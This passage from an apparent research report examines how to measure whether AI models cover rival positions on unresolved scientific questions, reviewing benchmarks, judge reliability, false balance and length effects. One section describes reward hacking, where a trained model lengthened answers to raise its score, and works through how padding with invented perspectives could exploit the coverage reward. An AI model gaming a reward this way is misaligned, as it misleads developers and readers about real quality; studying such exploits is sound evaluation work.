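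Specialists should therefore write down the positions they know before they see a model's list. Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many positions both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, from the overlap between two catches. Suppose the field has ten positions, the model lists six, and specialists name eight, including five of the model's six. The estimate is 6 × 8/5 = 9.6, and the combined list has nine positions, so about one is probably missing. The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If specialists and models overlook the same theory, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Human-written lists also don't stop the judge from accepting near misses.

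Leave-out tests suit pooled lists such as AstaBench's, but they cannot reveal a position that every system omits. An evaluator can make them more demanding by leaving out a whole model family, since related models can contribute the same points, which then stay on the list when only one of those models is left out. Even then, the remaining families may all omit the same position.

An evaluator can test the judge's matching directly with cases where the correct result is known. Lin included the official answers and an empty answer sheet among the texts to be graded. The official answers averaged 0.990, and the empty sheet always scored zero. To test coverage grading, a specialist could add a sentence presenting the plasmon position to 50 answers that lack it. If the judge finds it in 45 of them, its sensitivity for that position is 0.90. The evaluator can also add an invented mechanism to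 the list of positions, described in the same style as the real ones. No answer presents it, so every match is an error.

A judge might pass both tests and still make mistakes on real answers, where a position may be spread over several hedged sentences. The planted sentences should resemble this writing, and the judge should not write them. Planting sentences also tests only positions the evaluator has thought of, so it cannot reveal positions missing from the list.

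Human audits of a random sample catch common matching errors but can miss rare ones. If a fault affects 1 per cent of verdicts, a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Auditors who see only the listed positions will also miss any that the list omits. It is better to show them the question and the answer first, ask which positions the answer presents and which it leaves out, and then have them compare their notes with the list. This takes longer, but it tests the list as well as the matching.

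### Which jobs to give to models

It still makes sense to use models for some of the grading, because people are slow and often disagree. Lin's experiment shows that models can grade consistently when they have a good standard to apply. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for 0.2 per cent. When the same judge graded an answer again, it gave exactly the same score 73 per cent of the time. Six configurations of more expensive models gave nearly the same scores as the cheap ones.

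This consistency depended on the official answers. On twelve questions, Lin removed the detailed marking criteria but kept any official answer, and the judges' reliability stayed at about 0.88 on a scale where 1 means they are interchangeable. When Lin removed the official answers too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074. No people graded the exams, so the experiment doesn't show whether examiners would agree with the judges. The judges also gave all the essays nearly identical marks, however detailed the criteria were. Answers to research questions are often essays, which is another reason to ask a judge about specific positions instead of overall quality.

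The time required also favours dividing the work. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, people took about two and a half hours per question to write a list, compared with one hour to edit a model's draft. Writing 50 lists from scratch at that rate would take 125 hours, although difficult research questions would probably take longer. The lists can be reused for every model until the state of the debate changes. If each list has ten positions, testing 20 models with one answer per question requires 10,000 matching decisions. At a minute each, people would need about 167 hours, and the same again for the next 20 models.

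It therefore makes sense to spend specialists' time on the lists and on a sample of the verdicts, and to have a model do the rest of the matching. If specialists can write lists for only some of the questions, the evaluator can score the answers to those questions against both the specialists' lists and the model's to see how much the model's lists leave out. If coverage averages 0.83 on the model's lists and 0.50 on the specialists', the scores for the remaining questions are probably too high as well.

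## Can an answer score well and still misrepresent the debate?

Suppose specialists have written a complete reference list and the judge makes no matching errors. An answer can still score 1.00 for both coverage and validity and leave its reader with a false picture. For example, a short list for the cuprates might contain three positions: spin fluctuations, repulsion between electrons, and superexchange. An assistant could write:

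> There are three theories of pairing in the cuprates. Some physicists like spin fluctuations because magnetism is a familiar idea. Others believe that repulsion between electrons binds the pairs. In 2022 an experiment proved that superexchange is the cause.

The answer presents all three positions and no others. But it attributes support for spin fluctuations to familiarity, when supporters rely on how close the cuprates are to being magnetic. It gives no reason for the second theory, and it presents a suggestive experiment as proof, so a student would conclude that the debate ended in 2022.

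Requiring the "supported" grade for each position would catch the missing and weak reasons. To catch the false claim of proof, the evaluator needs to ask the judge separately whether the answer describes each position as established, still contested or abandoned. The evaluator can then compare the judge's replies with specialists' labels.

Adding fringe views to an answer lowers its validity only if those views are absent from the reference list. Even if every position in an answer is a serious one, the answer may discuss them all at equal length, as though researchers were evenly split. This lowers neither ratio, because neither accounts for how many researchers hold each position.

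### Weighting by support

Weighting positions by support, as in the quantum-gravity example, does take account of this. If *w* is position *i*'s share of support, and *m* is 1 when the answer presents the position and 0 when it does not, then

$$\text{weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a question has five positions, which 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 per cent of researchers hold.

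| Positions in the answer | Unweighted coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The two largest (60% and 20%) | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The three smallest (10%, 6% and 4%) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Only the largest (60%) | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All five | 5/5 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two scores rank the first two answers in opposite orders. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report both versions for OvertonBench. They consider the unweighted score more faithful to Overton pluralism, but introduced the weighted one because some questions have many rare viewpoints, and omitting a very rare view should lower the score less than omitting a common one.

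That argument has some force for research questions too. An answer that covers only the three smallest positions leaves out what 80 per cent of the field believes. A newcomer who relied on it would struggle to follow most papers and talks, yet it gets the higher unweighted score.

The argument against weighting positions by their support is that support may not match the evidence. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused many of them. Marshall and Warren were right, but a score weighted by doctors' opinions would barely have penalised an answer for omitting their explanation. *A dangerous balancing act*, an essay on science reporting, argues that science is not "a popularity contest" and quotes Boyce Rensberger's advice to apportion weight "according to the balance of evidence".

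Rensberger's advice is hard to follow when the question is unresolved, because specialists disagree about the balance of evidence. Supporters of superexchange and supporters of spin fluctuations, for example, would weigh it very differently. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) describes a scoring method that weights the points in a reference answer by importance, but someone still has to decide which points are important. An evaluator can at least measure a headcount.

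Weighting also makes it easy to score well by covering only one position. In OvertonBench, an answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524. Of the eight models, only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups may be harder to satisfy because their members disagree about whether an answer represents them. For a research question, the evaluator checks whether the answer states a position, not how people feel about it, so a model could reach 0.60 in the example above just by repeating the majority view.

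The unweighted score therefore remains the better main measure for a newcomer, but the weighted score is worth reporting too, because the gap between them shows whether the missing positions tend to belong to larger or smaller groups. On the political questions in OvertonBench, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had lower weighted than unweighted scores, which suggests that they often satisfied small groups while missing the largest.

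Neither version measures emphasis. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) scored models separately on whether they mentioned the values at stake in clinical decisions and on how much they emphasised them, with weights based on physicians' choices. The models averaged 0.85 for coverage and 0.62 for emphasis, so they mentioned most of the values but emphasised some much more than others.

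An answer would do better to explain each position adequately and state how much support it has than to match emphasis to support exactly. In a 500-word answer, a position with 4 per cent support would get 20 words, too few to explain a theory. A newcomer may also need more words on an unfamiliar minority theory than on the standard one. Research on journalism suggests that this approach helps, though perhaps not enough.

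### False balance

False balance means presenting two positions as comparably credible when the evidence strongly favours one of them. *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether readers could correct for false balance when a table showed them how many experts on a panel took each side. Depending on the experiment, the experts were film critics judging a film or economists judging a statement about the economy. Some participants also read one comment from each side and were told how the comments had been selected.

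The comments contained no information about how many experts agreed, so they should not have affected participants' estimates of agreement. But people who read them distinguished less sharply between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. They perceived less agreement overall, and fewer thought the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, those who read the comments were about one third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

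Researchers have also tried to counteract the effect. Northwestern University's *the dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes a study in which a statement emphasising the expert consensus led readers to give less weight to people who deny climate change. This is compatible with Koehler's result, since such a statement can reduce the distortion without removing it.

*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments in which a total of 887 people watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. Some versions had three advocates of vaccination and three opponents, and others had five advocates and one opponent. The researchers found no evidence that outnumbering the opponents reduced their influence. A short explanation of false balance before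 the discussion did reduce it, at least among highly educated participants such as university students.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about the cuprates, because the participants were not reading an assistant's answers and the questions had a clear majority view. They still suggest that an assistant should say outright when a position has little evidence behind it. Giving the majority view more sentences, or adding a percentage at the end, may not be enough.

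A coverage score can reward an answer for presenting a settled question as a two-sided debate. If both sides are on the list of positions, that answer gets twice the coverage of one that states only the accepted view. Weighting positions by support narrows the gap but does not close it. About 97 per cent of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, so an answer that states only this view would score 0.97, and one that also presents its denial as a serious alternative would score 1.00.

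Removing the denial from the list fixes the coverage score, but an answer that mentions the denial to rebut it then loses as much validity as one that presents it as a serious position. To distinguish them, the evaluator has to check how the answer describes each position.

People can disagree about which questions are settled. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* (2026), a review, criticises news reports that presented the US president's September 2025 warnings about the drug and scientists' rebuttals as two equally valid sides. It asks journalists to distinguish a debate among scientists from a disagreement between the evidence and a political claim. The same distinction helps evaluators compile reference lists, because an evaluator who took the positions from that news coverage would have listed the president's claim as a rival theory. Some scientific questions about the drug may still be open even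 after that claim is removed.

### How models handle settled questions

If assistants readily invented debates about settled science, a coverage score would make the problem worse. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether a user's doubt pushes them to do this. Cheon collected 135,000 responses from three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) to questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, varying the user's attitude from neutral to strongly sceptical.

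None of the models resorted to false balance. On climate change, Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones. Qwen asserted it somewhat more, in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed. An independent judge also found Llama's answer to the sceptical user more assertive in 63.6 per cent of paired comparisons, so the evidence for the change does not rest on word counts alone.

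When the user was sceptical, Llama's rebuttals of climate myths became stronger, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker. Qwen did not show this reversal. In five-turn conversations about climate change, Llama's statements of fact became weaker and its corrections of myths became stronger, so its average assertiveness barely changed.

A judge that graded answers from 0 to 3 missed most of these shifts. It gave almost every answer a low grade for false balance and a high grade for fidelity to the consensus. To check whether a model overstates a debate, evaluators should therefore compare answers in pairs or measure specific features of the wording, rather than rely on a single coarse grade.

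Cheon's models had only ordinary training as assistants, and a model trained to present many perspectives might behave differently. An evaluator can check for this by adding settled questions to a test of unresolved ones and requiring a plain answer to each settled question. A model that has learned to present many sides of every question would then do well on the unresolved questions and badly on the settled ones.

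### Coverage as a training target

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Yu Fu, Seongho Son and Ilija Bogunovic trained small models to cover more perspectives without being asked to. They used data from ValuePrism, which pairs everyday moral situations with perspectives written by a language model and reviewed by people. For example, the perspectives on playing video games when there is no work to do include personal happiness and a duty to contribute to society.

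More than half of the situations had perspectives that repeated one another. The researchers removed the repeats and discarded situations with fewer than three perspectives left. For situations with three or four left, a model wrote more until there were five, and people reviewed the additions. This produced 30,781 situations, each with at least five perspectives.

The training had two stages. First, the models learned from 16,000 examples to write a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. Then came reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. The score for an answer had three parts:

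- **Coverage**, worth up to 1.5. The program compares the answer's list with the reference perspectives and awards points in steps. For example, coverage from 0.4 up to 0.6 earns 0.9 points, and coverage of 0.8 or more earns the full 1.5.
- **Uniqueness**, worth up to 0.3. This depends on the share of listed perspectives that are distinct from one another.
- **Format**, worth up to 0.2, for following the required layout.

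To measure coverage, the program used a small embedding model that the researchers had trained to recognise when two perspectives match. A match required a similarity of at least 0.70, and each perspective had to be the other's closest remaining match. The program then set both aside, so rewording one perspective could not earn an answer credit twice. In a test with paraphrased perspectives, this method got every match in a set right 94.4 per cent of the time. The best language-model judge the researchers tried did so 81.6 per cent of the time and took much longer.

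The researchers then tested the trained models on situations from the same collection, using an entailment model to estimate how likely each answer was to entail the reference perspectives. They also ran OvertonBench with a judge in place of people. In the table, "prompted" models were told to discuss several perspectives, while "trained" models were not.

| Model | Average entailment score (out of 100) | OvertonBench score |
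|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

On the first test, both trained models beat GPT-5.4, a much larger model. They also kept their lead over prompted versions of themselves when Fu and colleagues switched to two other entailment models and a stricter threshold. The two models they tried with prompts translated into Chinese also stayed ahead. As a judge, GPT-5.4 gave the trained Qwen3 8B an average of 4.73 out of 5 for qualities such as clarity and depth, and gave the prompted version 4.37.

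The trained models' lead over larger models mostly disappeared on OvertonBench, where the viewpoints came from people. GPT-5.4 scored highest, and the trained Qwen2.5 3B fell well behind GPT-OSS 20B, which it had beaten easily on the first test. One likely reason is that the trained models had learned that the first test's lists consisted of values, rights and duties. The prompted models, by contrast, were asked for historical, technical and economic viewpoints, among others.

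Some of the improvement carried over to OvertonBench, where all four small models in the study scored between 0.030 and 0.091 higher after training than when prompted. With only 60 questions, the smallest gains could be due to chance.

These scores also depend on the judge's instruction, which Fu and colleagues reworded because they observed that the original often favours an answer that takes a single stance. Under their version, the judge gives at least 4 out of 5 if a clear and prominent part of the answer matches the person's view. They describe this as an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the original.

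The choice of instruction would matter more if a developer used the judge's scores for training. A model might learn to write one-sided answers that please the largest groups under the original instruction, or to include a prominent sentence for every group it can identify under the new one. For research questions, the judge would also have to check that the positions are serious.

### What a model can learn to exploit

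Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Fu and colleagues saw an example when they trained Qwen2.5 3B without the uniqueness reward. Its answers kept getting longer, which they call a form of reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the intended task better. The length levelled off when they included the uniqueness reward.

The extra text achieved little. On situations with five reference perspectives, the entailment score was 53.9 without the uniqueness reward and 54.6 with it, while the share of distinct perspectives rose from 91.4 to 97.7 per cent. Weighting uniqueness and coverage equally raised that share only to 99.0 per cent and lowered the entailment score to 43.7. The researchers therefore chose to weight coverage five times as heavily as uniqueness.

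The uniqueness reward discourages a model from repeating perspectives, but not from making up new ones. Suppose a situation has ten reference perspectives, and an answer lists six distinct ones, four of which match. Its coverage of 0.4 earns 0.9 points, and with full marks for uniqueness and format the total is 1.4. If the model adds ten more distinct perspectives that match nothing, the total is still 1.4, although validity falls from 4/6 = 0.67 to 4/16 = 0.25. If two of the additions match, the total rises to 1.7, so the model gains by guessing. The researchers did not report that their models padded answers in this way, but nothing in the reward discourages it.

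Rewarding F1 instead of coverage would penalise padding. In this example, F1 falls from 0.50 to 0.31 when the ten unmatched perspectives are added. But a model trained to maximise F1 against a list of cuprate theories that omits plasmons would learn to stop mentioning them. This could remove a serious theory from the answers every user receives, which is worse than wasting readers' time with padding.

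Every situation in the training data also has at least five perspectives, so a model is never trained on a question with one good answer, which would be harmful for research questions. A developer who adapted the method to science would need to include settled questions, reward the model for stating the answer, and leave short lists short rather than have a model add to them. The developer should also test the result on lists from a different source, since the comparison with OvertonBench shows how much a lead can shrink.

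### Controlling for length

Tests on *DebateQA* showed that longer answers can score higher even without such training. Part of that advantage is deserved, because a longer answer may explain more of the debate. A length control is meant to distinguish models that do this from models that only add words.

The simplest way to control for length is to cap it. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, had a language model write statements on behalf of Swiss political parties and measured how many factions within each party the statements represented. Each statement could have at most 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), because longer texts could inflate coverage. The generated statements were shorter than the parties' own press releases, which had no limit, yet they often covered more factions, so length cannot explain their better coverage.

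A limit of 200 tokens allows about 150 English words, or 17 for each of the nine superconducting mechanisms. That is enough to name a mechanism but rarely enough to explain why anyone believes in it, so a tight limit favours lists of names over explanations. A generous limit leaves room for reasons but also for padding. Testing the same model at 150, 400 and 1,000 words would show how quickly coverage grows with length, but it would triple the number of answers to grade.

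Dividing coverage by length works badly because it favors very short answers. An answer that covers three of five positions in 150 words scores 0.40 per 100 words, while one that covers all five in 600 words scores 0.17. A ten-word sentence that names one position scores 2.0, although it is the least useful of the three. Coverage per word is informative only when the answers have similar coverage.

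Reporting validity alongside coverage penalises padding with unsupported views without limiting thorough answers. But specialists would have to check at least a sample of the unmatched positions by hand, because the list may omit some real ones. Validity also doesn't penalise wordiness, so an answer that takes a thousand words to describe five listed positions can still score 1.00.

*Judge Like Human Examiners* found signs that grading separate, weighted points is somewhat less vulnerable to length than grading an answer as a whole. An evaluator also has to decide which words to count. Fu and colleagues report that their trained Qwen2.5 3B wrote 327 tokens on average, compared with 897 for GPT-OSS 20B, but they counted only the summary and not the list of perspectives that comes before it. That is fair if the reader sees only the summary, but then the evaluator should score the summary's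 coverage too, because a position that appears only in the hidden list doesn't help the reader.

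## What have the measurements found about answers to research questions?

Researchers have seldom asked specialists to grade assistants' answers about a field where the specialists disagree. The study of the cuprates by Guo and colleagues comes closest, because its experts graded each answer for balance. Larger studies have measured how complete answers are, or whether they mention that a dispute exists, but not whether they cover the rival positions.

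### Twelve physicists and six assistants

Guo and colleagues collected the papers cited in 15 review articles that their twelve experts had recommended and added 28 recent experimental papers, giving 3,279 in total. A language model sorted these into theory and experiment, and the study used the 1,726 experimental papers. The experts then wrote 67 questions. Some have agreed answers, such as the chemical composition at which one cuprate undergoes a certain transition, while others are disputed, such as whether spin or charge drives the striped patterns that electrons form in some cuprates.

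In early December 2024 the researchers asked six systems the questions. ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 could search the web. NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies, had the 1,726 papers. The sixth system, which the researchers built, retrieved passages from the same papers and had Gemini 1.5 Flash write an answer from them.

Nine of the experts graded the text of the answers without knowing which system had produced them. They gave each answer separate scores of 2 (good), 1 (ok) or 0 (bad) for balance, factual comprehensiveness, succinctness and support by evidence. A balanced answer had to alert the reader to different viewpoints where the community disagrees. Each expert graded only some of the questions, so the researchers kept a grade only if the same expert had graded all six systems on that question and quality. Otherwise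 a system could have gained from having more generous graders.

NotebookLM did best on balance. If it were no better than the other systems, a lead as large as the one it had over any one of them would occur by chance at most about once in 8,000 times. The custom system beat Claude (p = 0.003) and Perplexity (p = 0.014), but chance could easily explain its difference from Gemini (p = 0.54) and might explain its difference from ChatGPT (p = 0.07).

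### The papers or the instruction?

Guo and colleagues conclude that grounding answers in the experimental literature improves them, but differences in the systems' instructions may also explain the improvement in balance. The researchers told NotebookLM to summarise the "major different perspectives or points of view" and to prefer numerical results as examples of each. They described the custom system in its instruction as a chatbot that provides different points of view, but did not ask it to summarise them. They report no such instruction for the web-based systems.

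| System | Had the curated papers | Instruction to present different views | Result on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | yes | detailed | clearly the best |
| Custom system | yes | brief | no clear difference from Gemini or ChatGPT |
| Four web-based systems | no | none described | behind NotebookLM |

No system had the detailed instruction without the papers, or the papers without any instruction. The researchers could have separated the effects of the two by giving Gemini the detailed instruction and running NotebookLM without it. That would have added 134 answers for the experts to grade.

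The custom system had the same papers as NotebookLM but did not clearly beat Gemini, which suggests that the papers alone do not explain NotebookLM's lead. The researchers, though, attribute the custom system's result to its simple method of finding passages. It also used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lighter model than the Gemini that searched the web, so the papers may have compensated for a weaker model. A change of prompt greatly improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on *DebateQA*, so instructions can make a large difference. The instruction probably explains a good part of NotebookLM's lead on balance, but the study can't show how much.

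Layout and length may also have helped. One of NotebookLM's published answers has headings that begin "Perspective 1", "Perspective 2" and "Perspective 3", so a grader who did not know the system's name could see at a glance that the answer was meant to be balanced. Accounts of its answers' length conflict. The paper rates NotebookLM as marginally more succinct than the web-based systems, but two of its authors, Venugopalan and Kim (2026), in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, call it the least succinct of the six. If the second account is right, NotebookLM's answers may have had more room for competing views.

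### Ten expected items and three views

Even the best systems gave only a few of the ten items that the experts expected when asked for evidence of a quantum critical point in the cuprates. NotebookLM's closing summary clearly includes two of them, a peak in the specific heat and electrical resistance that rises in direct proportion to temperature. It also mentions changes in the Hall coefficient, which physicists use to estimate the density of charge carriers. A lenient grader might accept this as the shift in carrier density that the experts expected. The summary therefore covers 20% of the list under strict grading, or 30% under lenient grading.

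The experts traced the omissions to the way the systems search. Some of the most relevant papers in the collection never use the words "quantum critical point", and the systems failed to connect them with the question. A physicist knows that specific heat and ultrasound measurements are relevant to the scenario even if the paper doesn't mention it.

Although it gave little of the expected evidence, the full NotebookLM answer set out three views of the critical point:

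- A critical point near the composition at which superconductivity is strongest causes both the superconductivity and the unusual electrical resistance.
- The pseudogap, a partial loss of available electron states above the superconducting temperature, ends at a different composition from the charge order, so there are at least two critical points.
- The critical point belongs to some hidden form of order, possibly magnetic, that experiments have not identified.

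If specialists accepted these three as the serious positions, the answer would have a coverage of 1.00 even though it includes only two or three of the ten pieces of evidence. Specialists might not accept them, since the answer adds that the views are not necessarily mutually exclusive. The experts' grades for balance don't show whether the answer covers the serious positions either, because a grade of 2 means that one physicist found the range of views good but doesn't identify which views the answer presented or left out.

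### Too many views, and outdated ones

The panel thought NotebookLM's effort to present competing viewpoints was "occasionally excessive". They also saw a benefit, because students who see several interpretations can learn how unsettled the field is.

An answer about pairing symmetry shows how an attempt to present more than one perspective can go wrong. Pairing symmetry describes how the binding of electron pairs varies with direction. The binding has the same sign in every direction in s-wave pairing and changes sign between directions in d-wave pairing. NotebookLM correctly reported that the evidence strongly favours d-wave pairing, but then offered s-wave or mixed pairing as a second perspective. It based this partly on early measurements of one group of cuprates, although later papers in the collection had revised the conclusion drawn from them. It also cited neutron scattering, which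 does not probe pairing symmetry, as evidence.

A standing instruction to present the major perspectives applies to every question, including those with one good answer. Guo and colleagues asked for several perspectives only where the community disagrees, but they averaged the grades over all questions. An average can hide the fact that a system does well on disputed questions but also treats mostly settled questions as disputed.

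The web-based systems often cited popular articles and unreviewed preprints, and they sometimes presented speculative interpretations of experiments without any caveat. Venugopalan and Kim report that these systems tended to mix established theories with highly speculative ones. The panel suspected that this came from training on unvetted internet text, and warned that the authoritative tone of the answers could mislead non-experts. A coverage score would not measure whether an answer distinguishes established theories from speculative ones.

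Guo and colleagues say that their evaluation is not up to date. Between the grading and the writing of the paper, several panel members noticed that newer models handled text better. Several also got better answers by asking follow-up questions, but the study did not grade those answers. The six systems are now two years old, so their ranking is a poor guide to which assistant to use today.

### Completeness in 75 fields

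A panel of leading physicists cannot grade every field. Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHQA*, instead took their questions and grading criteria from survey articles, in which specialists have already summarised a subject. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They searched 660 leading journals and conferences and identified about 54,000 survey articles.
2. The language model GPT-4.1 mini turned sections of these articles into questions with reference answers.
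3. The same model removed questions that make no sense on their own, and questions to which good answers would vary too much.
4. For each question, it wrote a rubric of up to eight items. About 61 per cent of the items came from the survey article, and the rest from the model's own knowledge.

This produced 21,400 questions and 160,000 rubric items. Thirty-one people with doctoral-level expertise checked a sample and judged that 96 per cent of its questions reflected something a doctoral student might need to know, and that 87 per cent of its rubric items deserved at least a sentence in the answer.

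GPT-4.1 mini rates how well an answer covers each item from 0 to 4, and the researchers convert the average rating to a percentage. They call this percentage "coverage", but it is better described as completeness, because few of the items are positions. For example, one item is whether the answer mentions that a partial knee replacement preserves a certain ligament.

Yifei and colleagues tested 18 systems available in 2025 on about 3,700 questions, with a target length of 250 words per answer. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, which searches the web and compiles a report, had the highest completeness, at 75.3 per cent. Among models that answered without looking up sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 68.8 per cent.

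An answer can score 75 per cent for completeness while fully covering only half of the items. For example, ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 on eight items give 24/32 = 0.75, with only four items completely covered. Sonar Deep Research's results were similar, with about half of the items falling short of complete coverage. Some kinds of items fell short more often than others.

| What the item asks for | Share of all items | Not completely covered |
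|---|---|---|
| A particular citation | 8.3% | 89.3% |
| A limitation | 2.7% | 52.4% |
| A comparison | 14.2% | 51.9% |
| An example | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| A cause or effect | 15.5% | 46.3% |
| Anything else | 48.1% | 43.6% |

The missing citations may matter least, because an answer can cite a different paper that is just as good. Missing limitations and comparisons are more worrying for disputed questions, where a reader needs to know what each theory fails to explain and how it differs from the other theories.

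The true rates of incomplete coverage may be even higher. In a sample of answers from two other systems, the experts rated 12.3 per cent of the items as completely covered, while GPT-4.1 mini rated 26.0 per cent that way. Their average ratings differed by only 0.11, so the overall percentages are more trustworthy than the counts of fully covered items.

Experts in this study chose the better of two answers to the same question, and agreed with one another 84 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with them 71 per cent of the time when it compared the answers directly, and 74 per cent when it also used the rubric. These figures measure agreement on overall preference rather than on coverage. On whether an answer covers a given item, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the experts'.

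### Searching, length and the missing disputes

Access to papers did not help in this study, although it seemed to help with the cuprates. The researchers gave three models passages from a Google Scholar search, excluding the survey article each question was based on. Completeness fell from 68.8 to 59.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 64.3 to 62.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 65.4 to 64.8 per cent for GPT-4.1.

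The comparison with the cuprates is loose, because experts had not chosen these papers and nobody graded balance. Still, it makes it less likely that NotebookLM did well just because it had papers to read. Papers help only if the system finds the relevant passages, and a model that relies on poor passages may leave out things it already knows.

Length made a larger difference for some systems. When the researchers removed the 250-word target on a sample of 225 questions, Sonar Deep Research's answers grew from an average of 267 words to 1,431, and their completeness rose from 76.2 to 85.3 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research went from 268 words to 595 and from 72.2 to 78.9 per cent. Completeness stopped rising at around 2,000 words. In an earlier benchmark, experts wrote answers on similar topics that averaged 289 words, so readers must get through a much longer text to get the extra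 items.

The main limitation for unresolved questions is the third step of the construction. GPT-4.1 mini scored every question from 1 to 10 for how much good answers would vary, and the researchers discarded any that scored above 4. They wanted questions that different experts would grade similarly, which is sensible for a test of completeness. But this filter will tend to remove the questions on which coverage of positions matters most. For example, "What binds the electron pairs in the cuprates?" would probably score well above 4, because supporters of rival theories would answer it differently.

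The questions that remain may still touch on disputes, but each rubric starts from a section of one survey article. If that section explains a single theory, an answer can satisfy every item without mentioning a rival theory. The 75 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that research assistants convey much of what a survey article contains, but very weak evidence of whether they present rival positions.

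### What counts as acknowledging a dispute

Studies have set very different standards for whether a model's answer acknowledges that people disagree. *DELPHI* (2023), an early test on controversial issues, counted the stock phrase "As an AI language model" as an acknowledgement of controversy, so an answer could pass that measure without mentioning any disagreement. It separately used GPT-3.5 to judge whether an answer contained diverse and opposing views.

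In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu tested four language models on facts rather than opinions, using 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database. They were concerned about models confidently asserting one value when several are legitimate. None of the models reliably acknowledged disputes, and reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, did more harm than good.

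Unlike research questions, the claims Fane and Surdeanu describe have answers that depend on which sources and authorities a person recognises. No experiment could resolve the status of a disputed territory, for example. In the cuprate dispute, everyone recognises much the same journals but disagrees about what the results mean. A model might handle one kind of dispute much better than the other.

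A stricter test requires an answer to give both sides of a disagreement. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built *ElephantBench*, described in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, from pairs of web pages that gave incompatible accounts of the same fact, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth. A program looked for independent support for each account, and people reviewed the results, leaving 1,094 questions. The models had to answer from memory and were instructed to state every value they recalled if reputable sources disagreed.

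Kimi K3, an openly available model, did best among 32 models, including several released in mid-2026. It gave both accounts on 52.4 per cent of the questions, gave only one on 45.3 per cent and failed on the remaining 2.4 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both on 45.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 on 44.2 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol had also written the questions and graded the answers, which is a reason to treat the results with caution. But three graduate students who graded four models' answers agreed with its grades at least 90 per cent of the time (kappas of 0.82 to 0.88) and ranked the models in the same order.

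### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

Reasoning mostly helped in this test. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both accounts 14 percentage points more often with reasoning on, so without it the model evidently left out some accounts it could have given. Reasoning raised the figure by 0.7 to 4.4 points for Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, but lowered it slightly for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models.

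In one of the small models' failures, the answer acknowledged a disagreement without describing it. The question was what year Frederick Douglass was born, and sources give both 1817 and 1818. Without reasoning, the smallest Qwen3.5 model answered 1818 and added that some sources suggest 1817. With reasoning, it answered 1818 and said that "occasional variations exist", but did not mention 1817. A test that checks only whether an answer acknowledges disagreement might pass both.

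The results of Pan and colleagues and of Fane and Surdeanu need not conflict. Pan and colleagues asked for every value the model could recall, which gives a reasoning model cause to search its memory for a second one. Without that request, a model may use the extra reasoning to settle on a single answer, as the smallest model in Pan and colleagues' study did even with the request. Evaluations of answers to research questions should therefore test models with reasoning on and off, and with and without a request for rival views.

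To examine which accounts models leave out, Pan and colleagues also counted the documents supporting each account in a large web collection. When support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale, models gave both accounts 15 percentage points more often. The same increase for the more common account was associated with a 4-point decrease. These are correlations, and the collection may differ from the models' training data. They suggest that more text about plasmons might make a model more likely to mention them, while more text about superexchange would do little to help.

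Most of the questions concern everyday facts such as prices, votes and release dates, and some of the rival accounts are plain mistakes. Results were mixed on the few questions that resemble scientific disagreements. Of the 32 models, 23 gave both the global and the regional account of how much of the world the Little Ice Age affected, but none gave both reported years for the discovery of the Laetoli fossil footprints. A disagreement between two ideas may be easier for models to recall than one between two dates. If so, the 52 per cent would understate how often models can name both sides of a scientific debate. But there are too few of these questions to tell, and many research questions have more than two sides.

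### Tests with newer models

No published study appears to have had specialists grade 2026 models on how well they balance rival positions in a divided field, though several recent studies have done something similar.

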